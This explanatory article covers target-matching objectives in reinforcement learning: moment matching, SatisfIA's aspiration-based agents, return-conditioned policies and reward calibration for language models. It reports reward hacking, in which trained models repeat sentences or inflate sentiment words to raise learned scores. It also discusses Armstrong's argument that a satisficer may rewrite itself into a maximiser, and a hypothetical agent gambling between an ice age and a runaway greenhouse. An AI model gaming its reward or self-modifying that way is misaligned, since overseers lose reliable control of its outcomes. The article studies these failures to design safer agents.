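# Can a policy match a target score while diverging badly elsewhere?

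## What matching a statistic fixes and what it leaves free

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Developers usually train a policy to maximize a score or to copy recorded behaviour, but some training methods set a target number instead, such as an average reward of 20 or the average speed of a human driver. A policy can hit such a target exactly and still diverge badly on something else people later care about, unless the matched numbers determine that too. When they don't, simple arithmetic often shows how bad the divergence could get.

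### Basic terms

Most of the theory uses a model called a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the policy picks an action, a reward follows, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly at random. An episode is one run from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, with penalties counted as negative rewards. Because the policy and the environment can both be random, the return can vary between episodes, and the expected return is its average. Many papers also discount later rewards, but the examples below do not.

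In the simplest definition, a policy depends only on the current state. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, let it depend on the whole history of the episode so far, which covers any behaviour that does not depend on earlier episodes.

A moment is the expected value of a chosen function of behaviour. Mean speed and mean squared speed are both moments. The share of trips that end in a crash is also a moment, because it is the average of a function that equals 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Expected return is the moment that matters most in reinforcement learning.

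The occupancy measure is a much longer list of numbers, giving the average number of times per episode that the policy visits each pair of state and action. The expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its pair (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward that depends only on the state and the action.

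### Maximising a score, matching a score, matching a distribution

An instruction to maximise a score favours any behaviour that raises it, including unintended behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues optimised policies for one reward while tracking a second, in grid worlds and other small simulated environments. In 19.3% of their experiments, the second reward ended below a peak it had reached under weaker optimisation. This is one reason to consider setting a target score instead of maximising the score.

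An instruction to match a score penalises scores that are too high or too low. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) train language models this way in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. If a model picks a wrong answer on 40% of samples when the prompt hints at that answer, and on 5% when the hint is absent, their method pulls the 40% towards the 5%. The reward depends only on which answer the model gives, so the rest of the text can vary.

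Matching a distribution means matching every probability in it, and this is the objective of ordinary language-model training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that pre-training on text and fine-tuning on example responses both minimise a measure of distance between the data's distribution and the model's.

Some tasks do not require a learner to copy the demonstrator's whole distribution. A maths question may have millions of valid solutions that differ in wording, and the learner needs to produce only one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore require only that the learner's expected score be close to or above the demonstrator's. They prove that this is possible in some settings where learning the demonstrator's distribution is not.

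Which distribution the instruction names also matters, because two policies can have the same distribution of returns but earn those returns in different ways. Bäuerle and Vasileiadis (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind*, study policies that steer the whole distribution of returns towards a target. In their opening example, a single action moves a point around a circle and random noise then moves it further. An action chosen without randomness only shifts the resulting distribution, so the policy has to randomise to change its shape, and even then an exact match may be impossible. In their experiments, they also find cases where more than one policy fits the target.

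### A car with the right average speed

Suppose an expert always drives at 50 km/h on a certain stretch of open road. An imitator drives at 0 with probability q, at 100 with probability q, and at 50 the rest of the time. Its mean speed is

0 × q + 100 × q + 50 × (1 − 2q) = 50.

The imitator's mean speed matches the expert's for every q from 0 to 0.5. Suppose that driving at 100 causes a loss of 1,000. The expert never incurs this loss, but the imitator loses 1,000q per trip on average, which is 10 when q is 0.01 and 500 when q is 0.5.

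Matching the second moment, the mean of squared speed, closes this gap. The expert's second moment is 2,500 and the imitator's is 2,500 + 5,000q, so the two agree only when q is zero. But the measurements come from a stretch of open road, so no moment of the speed shows whether the car stops at a red light in town.

### Counting what stays free

A distribution over n possible outcomes is a list of n probabilities that add up to one, so it can vary in n − 1 dimensions. Matching a moment, which is the average of some function of the outcome, imposes one linear equation on those probabilities. If k matched moments are independent, meaning that none of their functions is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, then n − 1 − k dimensions stay free.

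A yes-or-no property has two outcomes, so matching one rate leaves 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 dimensions free and fixes the property's whole distribution. Imran and colleagues make this point about their method, and add that it doesn't hold for a property with more values, such as a graded quality score, where they match the rate of each grade separately.

The same algebra shows when a match carries over to some other quantity g. Call the matched functions f₁ to fₖ. If, on every outcome,

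g = c + w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ

for some constant c and weights w, then the average of g is the same weighted sum of the matched averages, and the match fixes it. If g has no such form, there is a way of moving probability between outcomes that leaves every matched average alone and changes the average of g. Whenever a distribution gives every outcome some probability, a small move of that kind is possible. So the guarantee holds for every target value only if g is a weighted sum of the matched functions plus a constant.

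Much of imitation learning relies on this condition. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) covers the case where the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features. An imitator that matches the expert's average feature totals then earns the expert's expected return, whatever the weights are. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) covers whole classes of functions, showing that a learner that matches the expert on every function in a class containing the true objective must perform as well as the expert. Neither result applies to an objective outside the class it assumes.

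The weights scale small errors in the matched averages. If every matched average is off by at most 0.1 and g has weights 3 and −2, the average of g is off by at most 0.5. Large weights can therefore turn a negligible error in each feature into a significant error in the objective.

When the features are powers of a single number, matching their averages also matches the averages of polynomials. *FGCARL* (2026), a paper on medical image segmentation, points out that two distributions with the same moments up to order M agree on the average of every polynomial of degree M or less, but may still differ.

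An example with a few fixed speeds shows how slowly the gap can close. The car can drive at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and the expert now drives at 25 half the time and at 75 the other half. The loss at speed 100 is again 1,000. A theorem makes the worst imitator easy to find. *Extreme points and faces in the moment problem* (Henrion, Kružík and Weis, 2026) studies the set of all distributions that satisfy k moment constraints. The set's extreme points, which are the members that are not mixtures of other members, put all their probability on at most k + 1 outcomes. A search for the lowest or highest value of another average needs to consider only these points.

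| Moments of speed that match | Free dimensions | Worst imitator | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (the mean) | 3 | 0 and 100, half the time each | 500 |
| First two | 2 | 25 (one third), 50 (one half), 100 (one sixth) | 167 |
| First three | 1 | 0 and 100 (one eighth each), 50 (three quarters) | 125 |
| First four | 0 | none: the distribution equals the expert's | 0 |

Matching a third moment as well as the first two barely reduces the loss, while matching a fourth removes it. Adding the function that matters, whether the speed is 100, would have removed the loss in one step.

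For a problem with S states and A actions per state, the set of possible occupancy measures has S × (A − 1) dimensions, according to Karwowski and colleagues. A small problem with 100 states and 4 actions per state therefore has 300 dimensions, and matching the averages of ten independent features leaves 290 of them free. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) describes expected feature totals as a projection of the occupancy measures onto a space with one dimension per feature. Policies whose occupancy measures differ only in directions that the projection removes have the same expected feature totals.

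### Why targets of 0% and 100% constrain more

The count of free dimensions assumes a target somewhere in the middle of the possible range. At either end of the range, matching a single moment can constrain the policy much more.

Suppose ten outcomes are possible and four of them involve speeding. A target of 30% speeding leaves 8 free dimensions, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and the target adds a second constraint. The target does not fix how the 30% is divided among the four kinds of speeding, or how the other 70% is divided among the six lawful outcomes. A target of exactly 0% rules out all four speeding outcomes, because probabilities cannot be negative, and leaves 5 free dimensions among the other six. Any harm that happens only when the car speeds then has probability zero, even if its function is not a multiple of the matched one. A target of 100% rules out the six lawful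 outcomes in the same way and leaves 3 free dimensions.

With several features, the "ends" become the surface of a solid. *Support Sets in Exponential Families and Oriented Matroid Theory* (Rauh, Kahle and Ay, 2009) describes the case of finitely many outcomes, where the achievable lists of averages fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Each face corresponds to a set of outcomes, and a target on that face rules out all the others.

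This explains why two moments were enough for the expert who always drives at 50. The smallest second moment possible with a mean of 50 is 2,500, so the target lies on the boundary, and only a constant speed of 50 reaches it. The expert who alternates between 25 and 75 has a second moment well inside the range, so many different mixes of speeds match both moments.

This stronger constraint holds only if the speeding rate is exactly 0%. At a target of 1%, all ten outcomes are possible again, and the worst of them could make up the whole 1%. A sample of trips with no speeding shows only that the true rate is probably low, not that it is 0%.

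### Three meanings of "elsewhere"

A policy that matches its target score can still diverge in other properties of the same behaviour, in rare bad episodes, or in situations absent from the data. These three kinds of divergence need different remedies.

Matching a statistic also leaves free any property of the same behaviour that was not chosen for matching, like the red lights in the driving example. Leaving such properties free can be useful. Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with an older method that trains a model to reproduce its complete response to the prompt without the hint. On two open-weight models, the older method made them much less likely to mention the hint when it had swayed their answer. Rate matching mostly preserved these mentions, so a person reading the model's reasoning could still see the hint's influence. However, mentions fell in one model's responses to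 the type of hint used in training. The reward was not designed to cause this fall, but it did not prevent it either. Imran and colleagues note that pressure on a matched behaviour can also affect a property closely tied to it.

Averaging over situations also hides such differences. Suppose a hint moves a model towards the suggested answer on half the questions and away from it on the other half. The overall rate of suggested answers is the same with and without the hint, although the hint changed every answer. Imran and colleagues use this case to explain why they count switches question by question.

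A policy can match an average despite rare bad episodes, because ordinary episodes can offset them. With q at 0.001, the imitating car drives at 100 on one trip in a thousand, and its mean still matches exactly. This can happen even when the occupancy measures are identical. An example from Laroche and colleagues has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". One policy continues nine times and then stops, so every episode lasts ten steps. The other stops with probability one tenth at every step. Both take "continue" nine times and "stop" once per episode on average, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same expected return under any reward on those actions. But a tenth of the second policy's episodes end after one step and about 12% run past twenty, so only the second policy would ever burn out a motor that fails after twenty steps.

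Situations absent from the data are harder to handle, because more detailed statistics from the same data do not cover them. Karwowski and colleagues note that an occupancy measure determines the policy only in states the policy visits, so its actions elsewhere can be anything. Gleave and Toyer describe a similar problem in inferring an expert's reward, where two candidate rewards can explain the demonstrations equally well but recommend different actions in states the expert never entered. An imitator may reach those states through its own mistakes. In LOOP, a small example from Swamy and colleagues, a learner can slip into a state with no demonstrations and keep making errors until the episode ends.

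A policy that perfectly matched the full distribution of episodes would also match the unlisted properties and the rare episodes, as long as the environment stayed the same. But this match would not determine how a car trained only on dry roads would drive on snow.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Work on matching often uses three distances, which are sensitive to different things. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

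In the earlier example, the expert always drives at 50 km/h, and the imitator drives at 0 or 100 with probability 0.01 each. The total variation distance is 0.02, because the probability of driving at a speed other than 50 is 0 for the expert and 0.02 for the imitator. The Wasserstein distance is 1 km/h, because 2% of the probability has to move by 50. The KL divergence with the expert first is −ln 0.98, or about 0.020 nats. With the imitator first it is infinite, because the imitator sometimes drives at speeds the expert never does.

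If the imitator's two stray speeds were 49 and 51, only the Wasserstein distance would change, falling to 0.02 km/h. Total variation and KL divergence do not depend on how far apart two speeds are.

Total variation directly bounds harm. For any loss between 0 and 1,000, the two drivers' average losses differ by at most 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, and for the loss at speed 100 the actual difference is 10. KL divergence bounds harm indirectly, because total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). Here that bound is 0.10, five times the true total variation.

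The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence is a design choice that affects which differences it penalizes. Huang and colleagues explain that the data's distribution comes first in pre-training and in fine-tuning on example responses. On-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities for texts the student wrote, puts the student's distribution first. If the expert's distribution comes first, the imitator's occasional trip at 100 adds almost nothing to the divergence, but putting the imitator's first makes the divergence infinite if the imitator ever drives at a speed the expert never uses.

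## An agent told to hit an expected total

A single mean is the weakest of the targets described so far, and some AI safety researchers propose making it an agent's whole goal. SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research started with a colleague, designs agents that must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given value, called an aspiration. The quantity could be the number of apples in a household or the global mean temperature, and more of it need not be better. The project's members doubt that anyone can write down an objective that a very capable agent could safely maximise, so they look for designs that don't maximise one.

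An aspiration fixes only one average, so many different policies can meet it. Heitzig and his collaborators want to use this freedom to choose safer behaviour, but it also allows policies that nobody would want.

### "Exactly" and "at least"

Aspirations resemble satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's 1950s term for choosing an option that is good enough. A satisficer with a threshold of 20 accepts any policy whose expected return is 20 or more. If any policy meets the threshold, the maximising policy does too, so satisficing permits maximising.

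Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may have a reason to maximise. His example is an agent that is satisfied once it expects nine paperclips, for instance when it is 90% sure of having made ten. It could search for a strategy that achieves this, or turn itself into a maximiser and leave the search to the new agent. Because a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, switching gives at least as much expected utility as remaining a satisficer, unless other agents punish maximisers. If the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is easier. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless very good safeguards prevent them from rewriting themselves this way.

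A commenter on the post added a case where only the rewrite works. A game-show contestant wants an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse it and get 10, so she expects exactly 9.

Another commenter objected that the argument depends on having no upper limit, and that an agent that values only an expected number between 8 and 11 would avoid becoming a maximiser because a maximiser would overshoot. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the remaining disagreement was about words.

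An exact target sets the same kind of upper limit. An agent whose expected total must be 9 paperclips fails if it expects 10, so it can't meet the goal by becoming a maximiser unless 9 is the highest total it could expect. It might still build a maximiser to do part of the job. SatisfIA acknowledges this problem but leaves it out of scope for now.

### The climate lottery

The project's basic method appears in *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm*, which starts with a short proof that an agent can hit any expected total between the lowest and the highest possible. Let m be the lowest expected total of any policy, M the highest, and E a target between them. If m equals M, every policy hits the target. Otherwise the agent tosses a weighted coin once, at the start. With probability

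p = (E − m) / (M − m)

it follows the maximising policy for the whole episode, and otherwise it follows the minimising one. Its expected total is

pM + (1 − p)m = m + p(M − m) = E.

No policy can hit a target below m or above M, by definition. The proof also assumes that the agent's model of the world predicts correctly.

Heitzig and his collaborators call this guarantee trivial and show how badly an agent that meets it could behave. Suppose people ask an agent to restore the pre-industrial climate and measure success by the global mean temperature. The agent could randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with odds that make the expected temperature correct. For example, if the ice age led to −50°C and the greenhouse effect to 50°C, a 64% chance of the greenhouse effect would give an expected temperature of 14°C.

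The agent could also toss the coin again at every step. The expected total changes continuously with the coin's probability, so some fixed probability must give the right total, but it is unclear how to compute it in practice. Over a long episode the extremes might largely cancel, but the agent would still take an extreme action at every step.

### How Algorithm 1 works

Algorithm 1 from *Aspiration-based designs 2* hits the same targets with more moderate actions where it can. Before the episode starts, the agent works backwards from the end and computes the lowest and highest expected total that it could still collect from each state. It does the same for each action in each state. These ranges are the feasibility intervals. The agent then repeats five steps:

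1. For each action, move the current target to the nearest value inside that action's feasibility interval. The result is the action's own target.
2. Pick two candidate actions, one whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it.
3. Find the probability p of the higher candidate that makes the average of the two action targets equal the current target. If the two are equal, any p works, and the algorithm uses one half.
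4. Draw one of the candidates with these probabilities, take that action and observe the new state.
5. Set a new target. If the action's target lay a fraction λ of the way up the action's interval, place the new target the same fraction λ of the way up the new state's interval.

Step 5 adjusts for good or bad luck without changing the average. Each end of an action's interval is the average, over the possible next states, of what the move adds to the total plus the corresponding end of the next state's interval. Points a fraction λ of the way up the next states' intervals, plus what the move adds, therefore average to the point the same fraction of the way up the action's interval. Working backwards from the last step, Heitzig and his collaborators prove that the expected total equals the original target. The proof requires a feasible target, a correct model and a finite environment that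 never returns to an earlier state.

### Shopping for apples

In the post's worked example, an agent at home can walk to the market, take public transport or stay in. Walking always gets the agent to the market. Public transport gets it there in time with probability 2/3, and otherwise the agent comes home with nothing. At the market, the agent buys one or two packs of three apples. The feasibility interval is 3 to 6 apples for walking, 2 to 4 for public transport and 0 for staying in, so the interval for the starting state is 0 to 6.

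Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. Step 1 gives walking a target of 3, public transport 2.5, and staying in 0. If the candidates are staying in and walking, the agent walks with probability 2.5/3 = 5/6. Its target at the market is then 3, so it buys one pack.

If the candidates are staying in and public transport, the agent always takes public transport, because that action's target is already 2.5, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the agent reaches the market, its new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, so it buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4.

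| Policy | 0 apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay in | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| Lottery between the extreme policies | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

All three policies match the target expected total exactly, but the chance of getting nothing ranges from one in six to more than half. Algorithm 1 can produce either of the first two, depending on which candidates the agent picks in step 2.

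For this household the difference may not matter much. It eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep about 5 in reserve, so each week it sets the target to 21 + (5 − x), where x is the current stock. A shortfall raises the next week's target, and over many weeks the deviations probably average out. A task done only once, such as restoring the climate, offers no later chance to make up for a bad outcome.

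An agent running Algorithm 1 can still behave in extreme ways. When an action cannot meet the current target, the algorithm sets that action's target to one end of the action's interval. If the agent takes that action, it behaves like a maximiser or a minimiser for the rest of the episode. Heitzig and his collaborators considered a variant that avoids this by also rescaling in step 1, so that each action's target has the same relative position in the action's interval as the current target has in the state's interval. They rejected it because it makes the totals vary too much.

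They justify this with a two-day example in which the agent can buy zero or one apple per day and the target is one apple. Since the target is in the middle of the possible range, 0 to 2, the variant also sets each action's target to the middle of its range. "Buy none" has a range of 0 to 1 and gets a target of 0.5, while "buy one" has a range of 1 to 2 and gets a target of 1.5. The agent chooses between them with equal probability. Whichever it chooses, its target for the second day is 0.5 apples, so it again chooses with equal probability. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Algorithm 1 always gets exactly one apple. A target of 1 is within both actions' ranges, so step 1 leaves it unchanged, and on the second day the agent buys an apple only if it bought none on the first.

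### Using the freedom for safety

Step 2 allows many pairs of candidates, so Heitzig's group adds safety criteria for choosing among them. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes several. An agent could prefer actions that keep the variance of the total low, or it could stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. The paper measures closeness by the KL divergence with the agent's policy as the first argument, which heavily penalises actions that the default policy almost never takes.

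A third criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. It is the highest entropy that any policy could give to the sequence of future states. If the agent could bring about eight different futures in an otherwise predictable environment, the disordering potential is ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. With two possible futures, it is about 0.7 nats. An agent that prefers low values tends to avoid states where a failure could have many different consequences.

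Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these criteria outright, because optimisation itself can cause the harm they want to prevent. The agent should instead draw candidate actions at random, with a higher probability for those that score well. They add that a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to pick an unusually harmful one.

The project's own tests show that simple criteria for preventing extreme actions can fail. An agent has seven days to gather 14 apples and can pick or eat at most six a day, so picking two a day would be enough. Heitzig and his collaborators designed two criteria to keep its actions moderate. With the first, which favours actions that keep the target near the middle of the feasible range, the agent picks six apples, six more and then two, and rests for the remaining four days. With the second, which favours small daily changes, it does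 nothing for four days and then picks two, six and six. In both cases the agent picks the daily maximum on two days. They attribute this to both criteria looking only one step ahead.

Criteria that look further ahead have a different limit, because SatisfIA deliberately chooses criteria that depend little on human values. Disordering potential depends on how varied the possible futures are, not how good they are. Two states that each lead to eight futures get the same score, even if one of those futures includes a poisoned reservoir. The only proved guarantee concerns the expected total, and the project's members warn that even a long list of criteria may omit something important. They add that strictly minimising the combined score would then repeat the mistake of maximising a flawed objective.

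### Several totals at once

When people can name a harm in advance, they can make it part of the target. Dima and colleagues extend the method to any number of quantities, and the target can be a region of acceptable averages. One of their examples is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. A quantity can also be the probability of an event, so a user could ask for ten apples on average and at most a 1% chance of an accident.

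With d quantities, the achievable averages fill a many-sided solid instead of an interval. The algorithm works inside a simpler shape, a triangle for two quantities or a tetrahedron for three, whose corners are the expected totals of d + 1 reference policies. At each step the agent picks one candidate action freely, then d + 1 others, one for each corner, that can pull the average back towards that corner. It gives the freely chosen action as much probability as the target allows.

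Dima and colleagues prove that the computing time per step grows linearly with the number of actions and polynomially with d, and does not depend on the number of states. Before the episode, the agent must find its reference policies, and each attempt takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. Dima and colleagues could not prove how many attempts the agent needs, but experiments in small random environments suggest that the number grows in proportion to d. If the attempts scattered evenly in all directions around the target, the expected number would be exactly 2d + 1, or 7 for three quantities. Even so, a realistic environment can have far too many states for the agent to list.

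### Learning to hit a target

Heitzig and an intern first tried to train such agents by trial and error, before the project turned to planning. They modified Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the expected return after each action. In the simplest version, the agent aims at every step for a value that lies a fixed fraction λ of the way from its worst action's value to its best action's value. The return rose in proportion to λ when actions affected only the immediate reward, but not in other environments. In one small example the expected return is 20λ², so setting λ to one half gives 5, whereas a proportional return would be 10. A user who wants a particular return therefore can't tell in advance which λ to choose.

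A second version subtracts each reward from the target as the agent receives it. This fails when a lucky reward exceeds the remaining target. In the paper's example, the target is 10, and half the time the first step gives a reward of 15. The remaining target is then −5, which the agent cannot reach. In the other half of the episodes it collects exactly 10, so its average total is 12.5.

Rescaling the target, as Algorithm 1 does, solves this problem in theory but gave worse results than subtraction in the experiments. A maximiser only has to rank the best action first, whereas an agent that rescales needs accurate values. If all its estimates are half the true values, a maximiser still picks the right action, but an agent aiming for 10 may collect 20. Estimates were too low early in training. In the simplest test, where the agent repeatedly chose between options with noisy rewards, it began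 every episode by taking the most rewarding options, whatever its target. Later in training it learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of each episode, which brought its average return closer to the target.

The intern then trained separate upper and lower estimates. After a million training steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction in that test and in a boat-racing game on a grid. The method still performed poorly on an empty grid where the agent only had to find the exit. SatisfIA moved to planning with a known model because the problems came more from the learning algorithms than from the policies it wanted to study. Preliminary experiments by Dima and colleagues suggest that learning can work for a single quantity.

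### Asking a trained model for a return

The closest existing design that SatisfIA knows of is the Decision Transformer, a network trained on recorded episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the network predicts the next action from recent states, recent actions and the return-to-go, which is the reward collected over the rest of the episode. When a user requests a return, the network outputs actions that preceded such returns in the data, without ever estimating how good an action is on average. The transformer seems to matter little. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller network that also conditions on returns does as well on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks.

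The method can fail when outcomes depend on chance, because a high return may come from a poor action and good luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a game of three actions, which the recorded data contain equally often. The safe action always pays 1. One of the two gambles also pays 1 half the time, but loses 2.5 on average. Among the recorded episodes that paid 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used this gamble. An agent asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions, and its average return is

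(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data does not help, because the proportions are already correct. The agent can copy the actions from lucky episodes, but it cannot reproduce the luck. Paster and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, an agent trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an episode reached the goal reveals nothing extra about how the environment's random events turned out.

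Their remedy, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups that reflect what the agent did and carry no information about its luck. It then labels each episode with its group's average return and trains the agent on those labels. In the gambling game, the best average return rose from −0.02 to the maximum of 1. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, the ordinary method won at most about 60% of games. With ESPER, users could set the win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. But ESPER has to learn to predict the environment, so it may fail where prediction is hard.

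Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, partly defends the wider practice of copying actions from successful episodes. He proves that exact copying never lowers the success rate, as long as "success" is what people want. The guarantee is only relative to the recorded behaviour, so the agent may still fall far short of what the user asked for. In one of his examples, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and appear equally often in the data. An agent that copies the successes succeeds 50.005% of the time, up from 50% in the data.

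Treating every return above a threshold as a success, then copying the successes, can lower the average reward. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1. One option reliably gives about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often give close to 0 or close to 1. Moderately high thresholds favour the reliable option. At the highest thresholds, the volatile options are more likely to exceed them, and the average reward falls below that of the original random choice. Russo also describes a safer rule, which scales returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. Copying the successes then can't lower the expected return.

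Agents can also miss a requested return for reasons other than luck. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several Decision Transformer variants on simulated robots and found large gaps between the requested and achieved returns. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing the request made almost no difference. Their method adds a penalty when a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value, and the achieved returns then follow the requests much more closely. But the penalty enforces only the order of the returns, so an agent that delivered 50 for a request of 100 and 60 for a request of 200 would incur no penalty.

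## Language models trained to match the reward of human examples

An example answer can supply the target score for a language model. *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2024) introduces Reward Calibration from Demonstration, which trains a model to match the score of an example answer to each prompt instead of maximizing the score. In a summarization experiment, the model matched the examples' scores almost perfectly but wrote more than three times as much text.

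### Reward over-optimisation

Developers often fine-tune language models against a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of answers to score any text. The score only estimates what people would think of the text. As training raises the score, quality tends to improve at first, then fall while the score keeps rising, a pattern called reward over-optimisation.

Measuring it with human raters is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked what the large one gave the results. In best-of-n, the simplest method they studied, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The large model's score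 then followed the curve

d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000.

Maximising a learned reward can make a model's answers much worse. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model this way. After one pass through the data, its answers were more than twice as long as its earlier version's and, after correcting for length, won only 0.1% of comparisons against them.

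The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but developers have to find the right strength by trial and error. Rita and colleagues instead trained the model to match the reward of human examples.

### What minimises the squared distance

Their method gives each text that the model writes a reward of

−(score of the model's text − score of the example)².

The model therefore gains nothing by pushing the score past the example's.

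Because the model writes at random, training minimises the expected squared distance. For a given prompt, let R be the score of the model's text and D the score of an example drawn from the available ones. The model writes without seeing the example, so R and D are independent, and

E[(R − D)²] = (E[R] − E[D])² + Var(R) + Var(D).

Training cannot change Var(D). It can shrink the first term by moving the model's average score to the examples' average, and the second term by making all the model's texts score the same.

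With one example per prompt, Var(D) is zero, and the model reaches the minimum only if every text it might write scores the same as the example. This is stricter than requiring only the mean score to match. If the example scores 4, a model whose texts score 0 half the time and 8 the other half has the right mean, but its expected squared distance from the example's score is 16.

When a prompt has several human examples, the optimal policy no longer reproduces the spread of their scores. If two people's answers score 2 and 6, a model that always scores 4 has an expected squared distance of 4 from the human scores. A model that copied both people perfectly, scoring 2 half the time and 6 the other half, would have an expected squared distance of 8. Any policy that always writes texts scoring 4 is therefore optimal, even though neither person wrote such a text.

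Rita and colleagues use one example per prompt, so the model's outputs can keep the spread of scores across prompts. But a new prompt comes without an example, so the model has to infer the right score from the prompt alone. If it cannot distinguish prompts whose examples score 2 from those whose examples score 6, it does best by aiming for 4 on all of them.

This reward depends only on a text's score. A summary of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a summary of 140 earn the same reward if both score 4. Which kind the model ends up writing depends largely on how it wrote before training. Rita and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies more heavily on the quality of the initial model and the fairness of the reward model.

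### Wikipedia articles and film reviews

The first experiment used a reward that is easy to exploit. Rita and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to continue passages from Wikipedia. The reward was the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the same model gave to the continuation. Human text averages −1.95. When trained to maximise this reward, the model reached −0.19 by repeating its opening sentences. It reached −1.94 when trained to match the human score instead.

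They also compared the whole distribution of scores, using the KL divergence with the examples' distribution as the first argument. The divergence was 0.33 for the original model and 0.04 after matching. This measure pools the scores from all test prompts, so it would not detect a model whose scores matched the examples' overall but not on individual prompts.

A larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters then classified 73% of the human texts as written by a human, compared with 33% of the reward-matched texts, 20% of the original model's and 1% of those from the model trained to maximise the reward. Matching the score had stopped the repetition, but the texts were still far from human. One continuation, about a stone house in Illinois, described the stonemason who built it as "a member of the Coles County Historic Register" and the house as a venue for amateur fencing championships. Adjusting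 how the original model samples its words, with no further training, did just as well on both the log-probability and the share of texts classified as human.

In the second experiment, Llama 2 continued positive film reviews from their first ten tokens, and a small sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Real reviews had an average reward of 2.01. The model trained to maximise reward averaged 2.96 and wrote long strings of "beautifully", "brilliantly" and "superbly". The judge found only 9% of its reviews human-like. The matched model averaged 1.97, again a gap of 0.04. The judge called 93% of its reviews positive and 68% human-like, compared with 94% and 73% for real reviews, and 77% and 60% for a model fine-tuned directly on the real reviews.

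The classifier measures only sentiment, and the matched reviews could stray from the subject of the film. One begins by praising a well-told story, then shifts to praising a book about village life in India.

### Summaries with the right reward and the wrong length

For the third experiment, Rita and colleagues trained Alpaca, an instruction-following Llama model, to summarise Reddit posts, using about 22,000 posts with one example summary each. Each example was a model-generated summary that annotators had clearly preferred to another. The reward model came from the OpenAssistant project and was trained on several datasets of human preferences. The judge answered four yes-or-no questions about each summary.

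| Summaries | Average reward | Tokens | Good | Accurate | Natural | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4.14 | 40.2 | 94% | 91% | 80% | 41% |
| Original model | 0.45 | 115 | 56% | 80% | 94% | 89% |
| Fine-tuned on the examples | 0.03 | 43.8 | 76% | 70% | 50% | 74% |
| Trained to maximise reward | 5.64 | 95.2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 84% |
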